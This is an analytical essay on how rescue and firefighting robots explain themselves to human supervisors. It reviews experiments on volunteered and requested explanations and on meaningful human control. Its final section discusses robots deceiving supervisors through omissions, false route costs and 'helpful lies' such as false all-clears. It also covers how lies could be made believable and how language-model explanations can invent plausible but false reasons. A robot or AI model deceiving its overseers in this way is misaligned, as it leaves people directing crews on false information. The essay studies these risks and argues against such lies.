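In the 2018 map game, participants received an explanation only when they asked for one, which researchers call pulling information. A robot can also push information by volunteering its reasons. Chiou, Demir and colleagues compared the two in a simulated search of a collapsed building in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (2021). They concluded that robots should push information and that a moderate amount of explanation works best. Their experiment gives some support to the first conclusion but very little to the second.

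### Two missions with a hidden researcher

The experiment took place in Minecraft, in a building based on the one in Bartlett's study. Sixty people took part, with an average age of 22. They were told they would each work with an autonomous robot, but a trained researcher behind a wall controlled it and answered in the text chat, mostly with prepared phrases. This method lets researchers test a robot that would be too expensive to build.

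Participants tracked and recorded the search but did not direct it. They watched the robot's camera view on a monitor, partly covered by a wooden frame to imitate a remote responder's narrow view. They marked the victims and every change to the building on a paper floor plan. The plan showed the building before the collapse, the robot's intended route and the light switches. The robot turned on the light in each room it entered, so the switches helped participants work out where it was.

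After about 20 minutes of training, each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In each mission, four blockages forced the robot off its route, and four new openings gave it a different way into a room. The second mission was harder because it had more victims and a wall collapsed as the robot went past. Some victims were in a critical condition and "died" after 10 minutes.

Chiou and colleagues assigned 15 people to each of four conditions. In all of them, the robot sent routine status reports such as "205 is next" and "All clear". The conditions differed in how the robot explained a detour and in who started the practice conversation during training.

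| Condition | Explanation of a detour | Who started the practice conversation | Participants' other questions, such as where the robot was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | Given unasked, with more on request | Robot | Fewest |
| Explain if asked | Given only on request | Robot | In between |
| Trained to ask | Given only on request | Participant | Most |
| Never explain | Refused with a polite apology | Robot | In between |

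The researchers had planned only three conditions. But in pilot tests, most people in the "explain if asked" condition did not ask for any information, so that condition hardly differed from never explaining. They added the fourth condition to get people into the habit of asking.

### No significant effect of the conditions

None of the main outcomes differed significantly between the conditions. The p-value for the share of victims that participants recorded correctly was 0.728, which means that if the conditions had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 73% of the time. The p-value was 0.136 for map accuracy and 0.424 for workload. Participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly either. Chiou and colleagues had expected the robot that always explained to produce the best results and the highest workload.

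With so few people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a useful effect on map accuracy. The conditions accounted for about 9% of the variation in map accuracy, more than the 6% the researchers planned for when they chose the sample size, but the result was not statistically significant. For victims, the figure was only 2%, so there is less reason to suspect that the study missed a benefit.

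Participants whose robot always explained did not draw significantly better maps than those who got no explanations, although the map score should also have favoured them. The score counted the blockages and openings that a participant marked correctly, and the robot named exactly these in its explanations. A participant who read that a room was blocked only had to draw a cross in the right place.

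### The evidence for volunteering explanations

When Chiou and colleagues compared the conditions two at a time, people whose robot always explained drew more accurate maps than people trained to ask for explanations (p = 0.020). This is the study's most direct evidence for having the robot explain without being asked, but it is weak.

Four conditions make six possible pairs, and each comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. The researchers used a method that doesn't correct for this, and statisticians normally use it only when the overall test is significant, which it was not here. A simple correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of comparisons, gives 0.12.

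The comparison also does not cleanly separate pushing explanations from pulling them, because the group trained to ask differed from the first group in its training as well as in how it received explanations. People who had the same robot without the special training did not do significantly worse than those whose robot always explained. If the robot's waiting for questions were the problem, they should have done worse too.

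The groups also differed in Minecraft experience. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average self-rating was 3.3 for people whose robot always explained, 4.5 for those trained to ask, and 5.7 for those in the ordinary "explain if asked" condition. The difference probably doesn't account for the better maps, since the less experienced group drew them, but it makes every comparison harder to interpret.

The researcher playing the robot also behaved inconsistently. The robot pushed more information to people in the "always explain" and "trained to ask" conditions than to those in the "never explain" condition. Some of this was unavoidable in the "always explain" condition, because the researchers counted unrequested explanations as pushed information. But the robot was supposed to give explanations only on request to people trained to ask, so this does not account for the extra messages they received.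 Chiou and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency as a confounding factor.

### The claim for a moderate amount

According to the abstract, "a moderate level of explanations" best supported performance and situation awareness. This finding comes from two regressions used to look for links between what happened in the chat and how well a mission went. The regression for victims accounted for 20.7% of the variation in scores, and the one for map accuracy accounted for 14.6%.

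Both regressions allowed the benefit of explanations to rise and then fall. If the researchers entered plain counts, the part of the map formula that concerns explanations is

change in map accuracy = 8.65*n* − 3.80*n*²

where *n* is the number of explanations in a mission and the result is in percentage points. One explanation goes with a map about 5 points more accurate than none, two with a gain of about 2 points, and three with a loss of about 8. The curve peaks at 1.1 explanations, and the one for victims peaks at 1.0. The "moderate level" is therefore about one explanation in 20 minutes.

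The researchers counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations, so this result is weaker evidence for a very quiet robot than it seems. When the robot volunteered a reason for a detour, they counted it as pushed information. The robot that always explained had up to eight detours to explain per mission, so its partners probably received the most explanations. By the researchers' count, these partners received fewer than people who had to ask, because they had less reason to ask "why". Chiou and colleagues describe the partners of the always-explaining robot as having received a moderate level of explanation, although they acknowledge that their count may be too low.

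A count of zero can also have different causes. The participant may have understood everything, received the reason without asking, or asked a robot that refused to answer. A participant who asked "why" three times may have been lost, which would explain both the questions and a poor map. Because participants chose how many questions to ask, the curve can't show what would happen if a designer changed the number of explanations.

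The statistics raise further doubts. The regressions appear to treat 120 mission scores as independent, although they came from 60 people who each completed two missions. Software also selected the measures by how well they fitted the data, which tends to make them look more reliable than they are. For pushed information, the regression on victims contradicts the paper's text. Its curve falls and then rises, so a moderate amount would go with the worst results.

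In the same regression, results were better when participants volunteered more information and when robots asked more questions. Chiou and colleagues take this as a sign that communication should go both ways. They may be right, but better results could also be the reason participants volunteered more, since a participant who has just spotted a victim has more to report.

The paper contains at least one obvious misprint. It reports a correlation of 2.11 between finding victims and mapping accurately, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The number is probably a test statistic, and the p-value beside it is consistent with a weak correlation of about 0.19. The journal published a correction to *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* in September 2022, but the figures here come from the 2021 version.

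### Five steps to ask, two to receive

The argument for pushing does not rest only on these results. Chiou and colleagues point out that asking for information takes a person at least five steps:

1. working out what they need to know
2. putting it into a question
3. sending the question
4. watching for the reply
5. taking the reply in

A supervisor who receives information without asking for it has to watch for a message and take it in. In this experiment, to ask for information, the supervisor also had to turn from the map to a keyboard and type while the robot kept moving.

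If every step takes the same effort, pushing explanations takes less effort than waiting for requests only when the person would otherwise have asked about more than two-fifths of the messages. Eight unrequested explanations take 16 steps, while asking for three takes 15 and asking for four takes 20. A robot that reports every small detour to someone who cares about one in ten wastes their attention, even though each message is easy to read.

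The experiment did not measure these steps, and the workload scores do not show the predicted reduction. The scores may have been too high to show it, since they averaged 24.5 out of 30 and left little room for the conditions to differ. The researchers also suggest that extra communication may displace other work instead of making people feel busier. If so, the effect would appear in the map rather than in the questionnaire.

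The pilot tests are a stronger argument for pushing explanations than the difference between five and two. A supervisor who never takes the first step won't get the explanation, however easy it is to get. The robot can't tell whether a silent supervisor understands the plan or has missed the detour, and the same problem arose with the people in the map game who seldom asked.

Training only partly solved this. The people who had started the practice conversation asked many more questions than anyone else, but they asked for things like the robot's location. They did not ask "why" more often than people with the same robot who lacked this training, and their extra questions did not give them better maps. A longer exercise that made people question the robot's decisions might have worked better, since this one had them do little more than start a conversation.

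### When the video shows the reason

Chiou and colleagues offer a simple reason for the small effect of their conditions. Participants saw the robot's camera view, so they often saw the rubble or the gap in the wall when the robot changed course. They needed an explanation mainly when they had been looking elsewhere, for example at the map. This would explain why participants who received no explanations still produced good maps. It would perhaps also explain the lack of a difference in trust, because people need little reassurance about a robot turning round when they can see the obstacle in front of it.

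The researchers give other possible reasons for the result on trust. Participants spent less than an hour with the robot and were busy throughout. The robot and the participant also had the same goal, and the researchers suspect that explanations matter more when a robot's goals may conflict with a person's. Finally, this robot, like the one in the map game, made no mistakes.

A later experiment from Arizona State University, *Impact of Transparency and Explanations on Trust and Situation Awareness*, included problems that were harder to see. About 60 people watched recorded Minecraft searches, which they believed were live, and had to work out why the robot had stopped. Sometimes it was visibly stuck in a doorway, but in the second mission it might also have overheated, run low on battery or detected a gas leak. One group could ask the robot about anything relevant to the mission. Another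 had status icons and a map that showed the robot's current position. A third could ask questions and also had the icons and map, while a fourth had only a fixed map and answers about the robot's location.

The fourth group had significantly lower situation awareness than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. The icons pushed information and the answers had to be pulled, so this experiment does not clearly favour either method, too. The workload results slightly favoured the icons. People who had only icons reported a lower workload than the fourth group, while people who had only answers did not, but the difference between icons and answers was not significant.

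These results fit the idea that information from the robot helps when the picture doesn't show why the robot stopped, with two reservations. First, a fifth to a quarter of the points for situation awareness came from noticing a stop and naming its cause, which an icon could simply display. Second, if hidden causes made the difference, the fourth group should have fallen further behind in the second mission, because in the first the robot only got stuck. The experiment found no sign of this, although it may have been too small to detect it.

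### A supervisor without video

If the camera view made explanations unnecessary, they should become more useful as the view disappears. A supervisor with no video would not see the blocked door, so the map would stay wrong if the robot never explained. The difference in map accuracy between a robot that always explains and one that never does should then be much larger than it was in Minecraft.

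Explaining only on request should also work less well, because the supervisor would often miss the detour that should prompt a question. In one sample conversation from the Minecraft study, a participant asked about a deviation they had seen on the video. Status reports could partly replace the video as a prompt. A supervisor who has the planned route and reads "205 is next" can notice that the robot has skipped 203, even with no video.

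No published experiment seems to test this directly by giving only some supervisors video and varying the explanations within each group. Two studies come close in different ways.

*Joint Navigation in Commander/Robot Teams* (Summers-Stay, Cassidy and Voss, 2014) describes work in progress with a real robot and a commander at another site. The commander had no live video and had to ask for every photograph and updated map. A person posing as the robot's control system drove the robot and answered by voice. In an earlier study, the team allowed only written descriptions, which made communication very slow.

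In the main task, the pair had to find and photograph the doorways of five buildings around several connected courtyards. The researchers varied what the driver could see. The paper describes two sessions of about 20 minutes. In one, the driver could not see the photographs, and the commander requested 27 of them without a map. The pair identified nine doorways. In the other, the driver could see the photographs, and the commander requested only seven without a map. The pair identified seven doorways and got lost for a while. Summers-Stay and colleagues suggest that a commander who thinks the driver can see well assumes too much shared knowledge and says too little.

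Two sessions can't establish that, and technical failures cut short many of the others. The study also did not vary explanations. But it does show how often a commander may pull information when there is no video. The commander in the first session requested a photograph, a map or both 39 times in 21 minutes. Some commanders, however, kept track of the robot surprisingly well between maps from conversation alone.

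The other study, *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), did vary explanations while largely hiding the robot. Seventy-two people searched a simple two-dimensional building alongside a virtual robot, which they could see only when it was within two squares of their character. They worked inside the building rather than supervising from outside, but they depended on messages to know what the robot was doing elsewhere.

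The experiment compared four versions of the robot, all of which sent their messages without being asked. The first was silent unless it needed help. The second reported what it was doing. The third also gave reasons, for example that it was searching a whole area because its sensors had a short range. The fourth adapted its messages, giving most reasons only once and sending only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained. The researchers paused the game twice per task to ask participants where the robot was, what it had found and what it was doing.

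Only the robot that always gave reasons produced better situation awareness than silence, and only in the task where the person and the robot depended heavily on each other. Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that its explanations increased workload. The improvement in situation awareness fits the prediction that explanations matter more when the robot is out of sight. The results don't support the claim for a moderate amount of explanation, because the adaptive robot, which cut back its explanations, did no better than silence. But the advantage of full explanations over silence doesn't prove that they are better than reduced ones.

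People who received explanations also relied on the robot more, which here meant letting it rescue victims that the people themselves had found. This is a sensible way to divide the work when the robot is competent.

### Choosing the moment

A robot that offers explanations without being asked could wait for a quiet moment, or speak up only when it expects the person to be surprised. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) presented people with six household scenarios in which a robot did something unexpected, and asked how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation. People tended to want an explanation more when they were more surprised, but their answers also depended on much else.

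The Minecraft researchers assumed that every departure from the planned route needed an explanation, and they note that they had not tested this beforehand. The supervisor's surprise is a better guide to when the robot should explain than the route alone, because a detour around visible rubble surprises nobody. But it is still an incomplete guide, because supervisors can't be surprised by a detour they haven't noticed.

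*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) cites work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people preferred proactive explanations of failures to reactive ones and found the proactive robot more trustworthy and intelligent. These preferences are not evidence that proactive explanations improve the search, and the Minecraft study found no such difference in trust.

Refusals may be another case where the robot should explain itself without being asked. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues consider robots that refuse requests during missions such as search and rescue. They warn that people may doubt the robot's integrity when they are working in a different place from it. A refusal is much closer to a conflict of goals than a detour around rubble is, so Chiou and colleagues would expect explanations to matter more for refusals.

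The channel also affects how disruptive an interruption is. A supervisor has to look away from the map to read a chat message and use their hands to answer it. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) tested a robot that assisted teams working under time pressure. The teams' workload fell when the robot used speech to help them find objects and used lights to remind them of tasks. Speech might suit a supervisor who is drawing on a map, unless the radio is already busy.

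*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses the robot's own difficulties to learn when it should ask a person to intervene, rather than when it should explain itself. Participants supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot as it explored outdoors, while also accepting or rejecting the objects it detected. Before the study, the researchers let the robot explore without help to see where its software struggled. A similar trial run would have helped the Minecraft researchers, who had to guess which moments called for an explanation. It would show where a robot gets stuck or goes back and forth, but not which of its successful detours would puzzle the supervisor.

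## Firefighting robots and decisions about lives

Most explanations in the earlier experiments concerned routes and detours, where a supervisor's mistake mainly causes delay. In a fire, the supervisor may also have to decide whom to reach first, or whether to send firefighters in for a victim only the robot has seen. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied such decisions in simulations. Their results suggest that some explanations make people more willing to take over a serious decision from a robot, but they do not suggest that explanations give people more control overall.

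### Meaningful human control

People have meaningful human control over a machine if what it does responds to human reasons and it is fair to hold some person responsible for the outcome. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) applies them to firefighting. The first, tracking, requires the machine to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or works with the machine to understand what it can do, what effects it may have and what is morally at stake.

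A robot that always goes to the nearest victim fails the tracking condition if the commander wants the most badly injured reached first. If nobody involved understood that the robot chose victims this way, it also fails the tracing condition, and there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for a death, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Neither condition requires a person to steer the robot or approve its every move.

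### Setting priorities in advance

When a robot works quickly, a commander can't decide about every victim, but could tell the robot beforehand whom to prioritize. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of dividing moral decisions between people and software in a simulated triage task. People felt they had little control when their instructions took effect only later. The researchers suggested that explaining the instructions' effects in advance might help.

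*Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022), a Delft master's thesis, tested this with 34 people who played the leader of a rescue team. Each leader ranked five characteristics of victims: age, gender, level of injury, difficulty of reaching them and difficulty of rescuing them. The robot chose victims by the leader's top-ranked characteristic and used the next only to break a tie. A leader who put youth first and severe injury second would send the robot to a lightly injured 15-year-old before a critically injured 60-year-old.

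Half the leaders received no explanations, and the other half received explanations in two parts. Zhang chose this combination after a part-time firefighter had compared five types of explanation. The first part named the victim the robot would choose and the priority behind the choice. Zhang calls this a consequential explanation because it gives the consequence of the leader's ranking. The second, counterfactual part described what would have happened under a different ranking, for example "If you had put injury before age, I would have rescued the 60-year-old."

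| Measure | No explanations | Explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, overall (0 to 100) | 30.4 | 41.0 | 0.029 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 100) | 26.5 | 40.2 | 0.036 |
| Sense of control (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.10 | 0.869 |

The gain in situation awareness is less impressive than it looks because two of the six questions about what would come next were about whom the robot would rescue and why, which the explanations included. Three others were about what the robot would do if a victim's condition were different, and answering these required more understanding.

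The leaders' sense of control probably stayed the same because they could neither change their ranking nor overrule the robot once the rescue began. Knowing what the robot would do next was therefore of limited use to them. Six people complained of having too little part in the task, and one said, "all I could do was to observe the robot's actions".

The 17 people who received explanations also compared their two parts. Fourteen found the counterfactual part better at showing causes, and 11 found it better at showing how the robot had understood their priorities. They split almost evenly on which part was easier to understand and which better helped them predict the robot. The overall preference for counterfactuals was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and some participants had been too busy to read that part during the task. Still, a counterfactual shows a leader which victim would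 have come first if they had ranked their priorities differently. Thirteen of the 17 thought the explanations would help them set priorities next time.

### Handing over the serious decisions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman prefer to leave serious decisions to a person during the mission. In the arrangement they discussed with five experts in 2024, the robot estimates how morally serious each decision is, passes the serious ones to the supervisor and makes the rest itself. The supervisor can change this division at any time. The robot's explanations have to draw attention to the moral stakes without biasing the decision. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that an overloaded supervisor may overlook a serious decision that the robot has wrongly kept.

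*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes an experiment with 72 people, using a simulation based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its firefighting robot. Each participant supervised two robots, one after the other, as they searched 14 offices for victims. The decisions included whether to search for people or fight the fire, and whether to send firefighters in.

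To give the robots a measure of seriousness, the researchers had 54 people rate such situations and fitted formulas to the answers. For sending firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula is

seriousness = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

on a scale from 0 to 6. *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit, *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire, and both are otherwise 0.

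One robot handed the supervisor every decision that the formula scored above 3.5, and the other handed over only those above 5.0. If the building is too hot, the victim is far from the source and 40 minutes remain, the score is 4.47. The first robot would then ask the supervisor, while the second would decide on its own whether to send firefighters into the overheated building. With 25 minutes left, the score is 5.22 and both would ask. Survey responses suggested that people become uncomfortable with a robot deciding once the score reaches about 4.2, so the second robot kept some decisions that people would want to make.

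Overall, the first robot passed 71% of decisions to the supervisor and the second 19%. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference. Of these, 22 preferred the robot that asked more often, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people want more involvement. Participants did trust the first robot more on moral matters and overruled it less, but the 22 who preferred it were less than a third of the whole group. A greater worry for oversight is that almost half of the supervisors did not notice that one robot was making many more decisions for them than the other.

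### Explaining what is at stake

All participants learned what the situation was, what the options were, who was to decide and how serious the robot considered the decision. One group received nothing more. A second group also saw how much each factor, such as the temperature, had added to the estimate. A third saw the possible good and bad results of both options. (This is a fuller list of consequences than in Zhang's experiment, where the robot only named its next choice and the reason.)

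People who saw the possible results overruled the robots significantly more often than either of the other groups, mostly by making the decisions themselves. With the more autonomous robot, the difference grew as decisions became more serious, which suggests that the explanations did more than make people generally suspicious. In interviews, members of this group often gave human control and responsibility as their reason for stepping in, a reason that people without extra information did not mention.

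The effect was small, however, with an association of 0.086 between the type of explanation and what participants did, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The pattern for serious decisions is based on an average of about 25 decisions per point. Across all three groups, when the more autonomous robot kept a decision rated 4.2 or higher, participants took it over only 27% of the time.

Explanations had no significant effect on trust or on the overall score for meaningful human control. That score is the lowest of five measures: feeling in control, knowing the situation, understanding the robot, intervening at the right times and feeling responsible. It averaged 51% with the robot that handed over decisions more often and 47% with the other. This difference was partly due to the scoring. A supervisor who never intervened made no mistakes with the first robot, because it handed over every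 serious decision, but missed every necessary intervention with the second. Arguably that is fair, since a robot that hands over fewer decisions requires more vigilance. Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest of the five measures.

The experiment can't show whether the extra interventions led to better decisions. Most participants rescued every victim, whichever explanation they saw, and the simulated firefighters turned back whenever conditions were too dangerous, so nobody died because of a bad order. The participants were mostly young graduates rather than fire officers. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, a related student project by Negrila at Delft, found that people trusted the robot and rarely disagreed with it even in the basic version, so there was little for explanations to improve.

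No published experiment seems to have compared counterfactuals with a list of good and bad results for both options. A counterfactual would probably be most useful while priorities can still change, because it helps a commander check whether the robot has understood them. The list would probably suit a commander who has to decide now whether to send in a crew and needs to know what may happen either way. In the 2025 study, the researchers wrote these lists by hand from their own knowledge of the tasks, but a robot in a real fire would have to produce them from what it had detected.

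### Who chooses the evidence

A commander can make the final decision and still lack control. Suppose a robot reports a critically injured woman in room 207 and nothing from room 203, where a man is lying behind the door. The commander sends the crew to 207. The choice is free and sensible, but the commander could not consider the man because the robot's search missed him. When all the commander's information comes from the robot, the outcome reflects the commander's reasons only if the robot looks for and reports the facts relevant to them. It would also be unfair to blame the commander for abandoning a man they could not have known was there.

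This makes it hard to separate moral decisions from routine ones. The robots in the 2025 simulation always went to the nearest unexplored office, never leaving the choice to the supervisor, yet that choice influenced which victims they found first. Zhang describes a similar problem with drones, where a route planned to find as many people as possible would favour areas with young people over areas where the elderly live.

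A missed victim can also affect who makes the decision. In the formula for choosing between searching and firefighting, one known victim adds 4.63 points to the robot's estimate. If the robot wrongly concludes that the building is empty, its estimate drops from at least 5 to about 1, and it makes the decision itself instead of leaving it to the commander.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) responds to such concerns with a very strict definition of meaningful human control. Under it, machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but their autonomous behaviour may not influence the outcome of such a decision. Taken literally, this would prevent a rescue robot from choosing which room to search, so hardly any useful one could comply.

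A less drastic remedy is to show the supervisor where the robot plans to look. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) presents TEAMS, a firefighting system that proposes and explains intermediate destinations and drives to them by itself. A commander who knows that the robot is about to skip a corridor can object before the omission affects the evidence, but this doesn't help if the robot enters the right room and overlooks the person in it.

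### A robot's report and a firefighter's

Incident commanders have always based their decisions on reports from others. A commander in the street knows what is happening in a burning building mainly from the crews inside. If relying on reports ruled out control, no commander would ever have had it. *Meaningful human command* (2023), part of the weapons debate, likewise proposes understanding control in terms of command, and commanders routinely answer for actions others carry out.

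This reply shows that depending on reports doesn't by itself remove control, but it supports relying on a robot only if the robot's report is similar enough to a firefighter's. A useful test, from *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), is whether the person in charge knows the source is reliable and suited to the situation. Commanders learn this about their crews by training and working with them. No study seems to have measured how commanders treat the same report from a robot and from a firefighter, so the comparison has to be based on what each can do.

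In some ways the robot's report is better. Its sensors can measure heat and detect explosive gas, and it doesn't get tired. It can also send pictures, so the commander can check some of what it reports, and someone else can replay the video, as the firefighters in Tampa did with the tapes from the World Trade Center. This advantage shrinks when the robot sends conclusions instead of pictures, as RoboScout's system did with its coloured pins. In *FAR*, Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging propose an assistant robot for incident commanders that would detect hazards and provide automated decision support, which would leave still more of the interpretation to the machine.

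A firefighter can mention things nobody thought to ask about, such as a floor that feels soft or a child's shoes by the door, whereas a robot reports the kinds of things its designers prepared it to detect. The commander can also ask a firefighter "How sure are you?" or "Did you look behind the door?" and expect the firefighter to understand why the question matters. A robot can answer only if it recorded the relevant information and its software can handle the question.

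Commanders also know from experience what mistakes people make in smoke, and may recognise doubt in a familiar voice. They have much less experience of how robots go wrong. A second robot's report is also less useful than a second crew's, because two robots with the same software are more likely than two crews to miss the same victim for the same reason.

The last difference is who answers for a mistake. A firefighter who reports a room clear without looking has to answer for it, and may be endangered by the same mistake. A robot has no legal position, as Verhagen and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so people have to answer for what it does. The blame may fall on the manufacturer or the fire service, but the commander gave the order. Without a human witness to share the responsibility, the commander may carry more of it while knowing less about the source of the report.

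A robot's report is therefore close to a firefighter's when the commander can see the pictures it is based on, ask about gaps and draw on experience of the robot's mistakes. When the robot sends only its conclusion and nobody else has been inside, the commander has the authority to decide but little basis for doubting the report. Holding the commander alone responsible for the result is then hard to justify.

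## Explanations the supervisor cannot check

A commander who cannot see the corridor needs the robot to explain why it turned away, but has little way of telling whether the explanation is true. The same darkness, weak radio links and old maps that make explanations necessary also prevent people from checking them. A wrong explanation can do more harm than none, because the commander may use it to direct people as well as the robot.

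### Omission, falsehood and error

In the four-route example, the commander's old map shows routes A (4 minutes) and C (9 minutes) as clear and routes B (6 minutes) and D (5 minutes) as closed. In fact, A is blocked, B is open, and D has an open door but no floor.

If the robot takes C and reports only that A is blocked, the commander approves but still believes B is closed. A rescue crew would then also go in by C and lose three minutes each way if it moved at the robot's speed.

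Even the minimally complete explanation for taking B, "A is blocked and B is open", omits that the floor along D has fallen. On the commander's map, only a shut door rules out D, which is a minute shorter than B. The door would keep a robot out, but a crew with an axe could break it down and step onto the fallen floor. The robot chose its facts to justify its own route, but the crew may take another. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, since they rely on the person's remaining false beliefs.

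Suppose the robot takes C and falsely reports that C costs 3. This single update makes C look best, and it is harder to expose than a true one. A commander who has heard that A is blocked will question the choice of C on learning that B is open, because B costs 6 and C costs 9. If the commander believes that C costs 3, no true report about A, B or D can make another route look better. The commander may not suspect the report until the robot is overdue, and by then may have planned a crew's air supply around the shorter time.

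An error can mislead the commander even when the robot isn't lying. If the robot's laser scanner registers thick smoke in A as a wall, the robot will report that A is blocked, and the commander, who correctly believed A was open, will change their mind. The detour through B then wastes two minutes.

The problem is worse when the robot's model and the old map contain the same error. Suppose the robot has detected D's open door but not the hole in the floor behind it. It will plan to take D, and the minimally complete explanation is "A is blocked and D's door is open." Both statements are true, but they make D look like the best route despite the hole. The explanation leaves out the floor because it includes only differences between the robot's model and the old map, and both show the floor as sound.

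*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* requires every update to agree with the robot's model, which is the theory's only safeguard against falsehood. This rule excludes "C costs 3", because C costs 9 in the robot's model. The robot can still leave things out, and it can pass on errors in its model because the rule does not check updates against the building itself.

A designer could easily drop the rule that explanations may only correct the person's model. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, the program that searches for explanations can produce lies if it may try any change to that model. There are many more possible changes than corrections, so telling the truth may take less computing. The book also suggests ways to make lies believable, such as using a language model to find new facts or actions related to those the person already knows about.

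### Helpful lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked online workers whether a member of a rescue team may mislead a teammate for the team's benefit. The workers imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One group of 49 judged a person who misled another person, a second group of 50 judged a robot that misled a person, and a third group of 48 judged a person who misled a robot.

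Each group considered three situations. In the first, a searcher falsely reports that an area has been searched and is clear, so that the teammate will go elsewhere without discussion. In the second, a searcher explains a roundabout route by saying that a door is blocked, when the real reason is rubble in several other places. In the third, a searcher without a key blocks the teammate's path to make the teammate unlock a door the searcher needs to use.

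Opinion on the false all-clear was split between approval and disapproval, with no significant difference between the groups. People were more receptive to the lie about the door. About 60% approved of telling it to a robot teammate, and they still tended to approve when they heard that the robot would find out. Support for telling it to a human teammate disappeared when people heard that the human would find out. Across all the situations, people judged a robot that misled a person much as they judged a person who did so.

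*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* cites the survey as evidence that lay people are open to such lies when the lies are guaranteed to help the team. But respondents were told that the lie worked, which no robot in a collapsed building can guarantee. If a robot reports an area as clear because it plans to search there later, and then breaks down, nobody will search the area.

In a later survey, almost 500 people gave their views on three kinds of robot lie, according to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024). Stine Johansen of Queensland University of Technology summarises the results as showing that people will, in some cases, accept robots that can lie.

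The arguments for helpful lies are that a short falsehood may get through a weak radio link faster than a long explanation, and that a robot with better sensors may have more information than the person it deceives. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, where doctors have traditionally withheld bad news from patients and sometimes prescribe placebos.

The comparison also gives reasons against lying. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that support for deception has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. Placebos depend on trust, which wears away once patients learn that doctors deceive them. A fire service that uses the same robots for years would face the same problem. A commander who approves a plan on false grounds has also not really consented to it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* adds that the robot's information may be wrong, and that people may judge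 a robot that lied more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

The possibility of error seems to be a decisive reason not to let a supervised robot lie. A designer would presumably let the robot lie only when it was confident that the lie would help. But it would then also lie when it was confident and wrong, which is when it most needs a supervisor with accurate information.

### Explanations written by language models

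The survey also asked about an explanation that is true but played no part in the planning. Only 15% of the people judging a human teammate objected, and support was even higher when a robot gave the explanation. This tolerance matters more now that language models write explanations for robots, because a model can produce a plausible reason even with no information about the real one. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) lists among the risks invented facts and explanations that don't reflect the robot's internal reasoning.

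One way to reduce the risk is to have the language model look up the reason. The household system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* does this when a user asks why the robot can't perform an action, such as pouring from a bottle. The software checks, in order, whether:

1. the robot knows that kind of object
2. the action is in fact available
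3. the robot has located the object
4. a condition for the action is missing

The software stops when it finds an answer, and the language model puts that answer into words. The robot uses the same records to decide which actions it can offer, so the explanation reflects the actual obstacle as long as the model reads the records correctly. When the researchers gave a model the camera image without the records, the model was considerably less accurate.

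Many robots choose their actions with a neural network, which has no such records. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe what the network does in many situations and train a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate it. To explain an action, they take the tests that lead to it in the tree and ask a language model to put them into plain language.

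The researchers tried this on simulated rescue agents that cleared rubble and treated victims. Some agents did this as soon as they found rubble or victims, while others explored every room first. The researchers chose moments when both kinds would make the same move but then act differently. For agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases with the tree's help. It never did so when it had only examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about it, and instead assumed that the agent was rescuing people in the usual way.

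This kind of mistake is especially bad for oversight because the explanation sounds reasonable. It describes what a sensible rescuer would do, which hides that the robot is doing something else. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may guess better, but a supervisor still could not tell a guess from a reason the software had looked up.

Even the tree's explanations may be wrong, because it only imitates the network. Zhang and colleagues accept this and argue that an explanation only needs to be accurate enough to be useful, like the motives people attribute to pets. That is a fair defence if the supervisor wants to predict the robot's next move. But to find a fault, the supervisor needs to know the actual cause of the robot's behaviour, and a tree trained on normal behaviour may stop matching the network when a sensor fails.

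In their user test, 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with explanations made using the tree as with no explanation, and the results did not differ significantly from those with a human expert's explanations. People did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the ones written from examples of behaviour. Some realised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

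Participants also marked statements they thought were false. Their marks had no significant connection with the facts that the language model had invented. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such inventions, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with people having no ability to spot them or a considerable one.

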